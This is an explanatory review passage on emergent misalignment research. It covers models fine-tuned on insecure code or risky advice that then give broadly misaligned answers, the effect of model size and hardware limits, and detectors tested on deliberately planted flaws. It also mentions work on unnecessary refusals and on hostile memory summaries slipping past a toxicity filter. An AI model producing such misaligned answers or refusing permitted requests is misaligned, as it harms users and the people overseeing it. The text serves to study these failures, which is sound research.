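In the original study, the open model that showed emergent misalignment most clearly had 32 billion weights. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) made the effect reproducible on a gaming graphics card. The team replaced the insecure code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion weights, which takes only 8 GB of memory to fine-tune in full, not counting activations.

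A single rank-1 adapter was enough to misalign a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. Such an adapter can add its correction along only one output direction, so a researcher can follow one vector $v_t$ through training instead of billions of weights. To find sudden turns, the team compared the vector with its values five updates earlier and later:

$$\cos(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t)$$

The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed direction. Turner and colleagues found that the vector turned sharply during training and linked this turn to the start of the misalignment.

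Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) only partly confirmed this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained the same 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment, but with the rank-1 adapter the turn appeared only in the first phase, at about update 200, so it was not a reliable sign of misaligned behaviour.

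In the same experiment, Rao and colleagues found that a rapid recovery from misalignment was mostly due to answer length. After only 40 safe examples, the misalignment had largely gone, and it didn't come back when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. The frozen weights take about 30 GB at 16 bits, so a similar run would fit on a 24 GB gaming card with 4-bit storage. Runs this small make it practical for other groups to look for hidden causes like this one.

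### Does the effect depend on model size?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest test across model sizes. They trained rank-32 adapters on 12 open models, once with insecure code and once with secure code, and a judge scored the models' completions of 240 sentences on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version for seven of the models, with two random seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

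| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3 30B Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only the two largest models showed the effect with both seeds. Even at 4 bits per weight, they would take up about 120 and 350 GB, too much for a gaming card. Somebody who repeated the insecure-code experiment on such a card would therefore probably have found nothing, and might have concluded that the original result was wrong.

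The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 when GPT-4o was included. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the largest models may be responsible for this correlation, and that the effect of size is hard to separate from that of model family. They also used an outside estimate of 200 billion weights for GPT-4o. An earlier study they cite, limited to models with 1 to 32 billion weights, found the opposite trend, but it was not statistically significant.

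The choice of training data explains much of the conflict with Turner's results. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, including the smallest. This is partly expected, because some test sentences are about human safety, which is close to what the training data taught. The effect still grew with model size, and the correlation rose to 0.90. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study in which training on medical data made about 42% of answers misaligned in a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, but at most 9% in the 8-billion-weight version. Researchers can therefore use a small model to show that the effect exists and help explain it, but they may greatly underestimate its strength in a large model.

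Training settings could also have contributed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, for 43 updates. Rao and colleagues used batches of about eight, for roughly 700 updates per phase. Adapters tend to learn less well with large batches, so some of the smaller models may have learned less from the insecure code.

The type of data also affects whether stopping early helps. In the insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, models had on average completed 93% of their learning on the coding task before the misalignment became statistically detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early can usually prevent it, though some misalignment may be present before it is detectable. With medical advice, none of the models could keep 90% of the task learning and avoid misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a similar link in a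 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Misalignment increased as the training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

### How hardware changes an experiment

Limited hardware also affects comparisons between training methods. Pant compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on OPT-350M, the 350-million-weight model from the previous section. Pant ran supervised fine-tuning for two epochs but, citing GPU and memory limits, ran DPO for only one epoch and with an adapter. Supervised fine-tuning produced 28 helpful answers out of 50, and DPO produced 23. Pant names DPO's shorter training as a likely reason for the gap, so the result is weak evidence about which loss is better. With 50 prompts, a difference of five answers could also be chance.

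A second epoch takes more time but no more memory. Pant could have made a fairer comparison on the same hardware by running both methods for one epoch with the same adapter. Training would have been shorter than planned, but the loss function would have been the main difference between the runs.

The memory limit had a different effect in a study by Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*. SHARD teaches a model to replace unnecessary refusals with safe, useful answers that the model has written itself. As a comparison, the team trained seven models with DPO on 6,000 preference pairs:

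| Models | Frozen weights | Pairs per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16-bit | 64 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B, Qwen3.5 9B, Phi-4 14B | 16-bit | 32 | 188 |
| Mistral 24B, Qwen3.5 27B | 4-bit | 16 | 375 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16-bit | 32 | 188 |

For every model but the largest, the team put a full copy on each 48 GB card. At 16 bits, the 24- and 27-billion-weight models take 48 and 54 GB, so the team switched them to 4 bits. It kept the 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits by splitting it across four cards, at about 35 GB each.

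An LLM judge rated the 27-billion-weight Qwen model's answers less helpful after DPO, but DPO had no significant effect on the 9-billion-weight version. Model size could explain the difference, but so could the 4-bit weights or the doubled number of updates. Splitting the midsize models across GPUs too and using the same batch size throughout would have removed the other two explanations.

The comparison between SHARD and DPO has a similar weakness. Manoranjan and colleagues trained SHARD for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, and DPO for one epoch at a rate 200 times lower. The two losses need different rates, but one that low is more typical of full DPO fine-tuning than of adapter training. The team takes SHARD's lead as evidence that its gains don't come merely from extra training. That conclusion would be stronger if DPO had received a comparable amount of training and its own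 learning-rate search.

The team also lacked the computing power to retrain every model with several seeds, so it generated answers five times from the same trained adapters, using 50 prompts and two of the models. This shows how much answers vary between samples, but not how much another training run would change the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion weights but only one for 70 billion, for the same reason. In Schreiber and Goldstein's test, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 was significantly misaligned with one seed and not with the other, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

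Other projects have to use a smaller model from the start. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) used DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that answers questions about AI policy from a document collection. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 60.5% to 60.1%. The researchers say limited computing power kept them to this size, and warn that larger models may behave differently.

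Closed weights, like too little GPU memory, can prevent researchers from training the model they are studying. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, summaries of hostile conversations could pass a toxicity filter and still make later answers more hostile. They couldn't run DPO on that model without access to its weights, so they tested DPO as a remedy on Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter. The test can't show whether DPO would have helped gpt-4o-mini.

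### How far the results carry over to frontier models

The strongest argument for using small open models is that other people can check the work. Rao and colleagues could save the adapter every five updates, see how it changed, and correct their own first result. Schreiber and Goldstein, who used GPT-4o, had no access to intermediate checkpoints, so they could not test early stopping. They lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment in a single run.

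There is also evidence that adapters alone don't cause emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. The GPT models had full-weight training through OpenAI's service, while the Qwen models had rank-32 adapters trained on Tinker. The problem appeared with both methods, but this doesn't show that their effects are equally strong, because the model families also differed.

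The main argument against relying on such models is that a planted flaw may be unusually easy to find. An adapter trained on a thousand similar examples makes a concentrated change, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters often add strong new directions to a model's weight matrices. A detector might learn to recognise these traces of the adapter instead of the flaw. A flaw that develops over a long reinforcement learning run, alongside many useful abilities, may leave no such traces. Control adapters trained on harmless data can expose a detector that reacts to any adapter, but they can't show that it would find a flaw that arose differently.

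Results don't always carry over between model families either. In the work on activation directions, directions taken from Gemma or Qwen models were more useful for screening other families than directions from Llama models, and the most misaligned models did not necessarily provide the best directions.

When researchers plant a flaw in a small model to test a detector, a failure is more informative than a success. If the detector misses a flaw planted with a simple adapter, there is little reason to trust it on a frontier model. If it finds the flaw, it may still fail on larger models or on flaws that nobody planted. To check whether a result holds as models get larger, a small group can start by repeating the experiment on several sizes from one model family, with the same precision, batch size and number of seeds. It can then use hosted training to add at least one model too large for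 its own machines.
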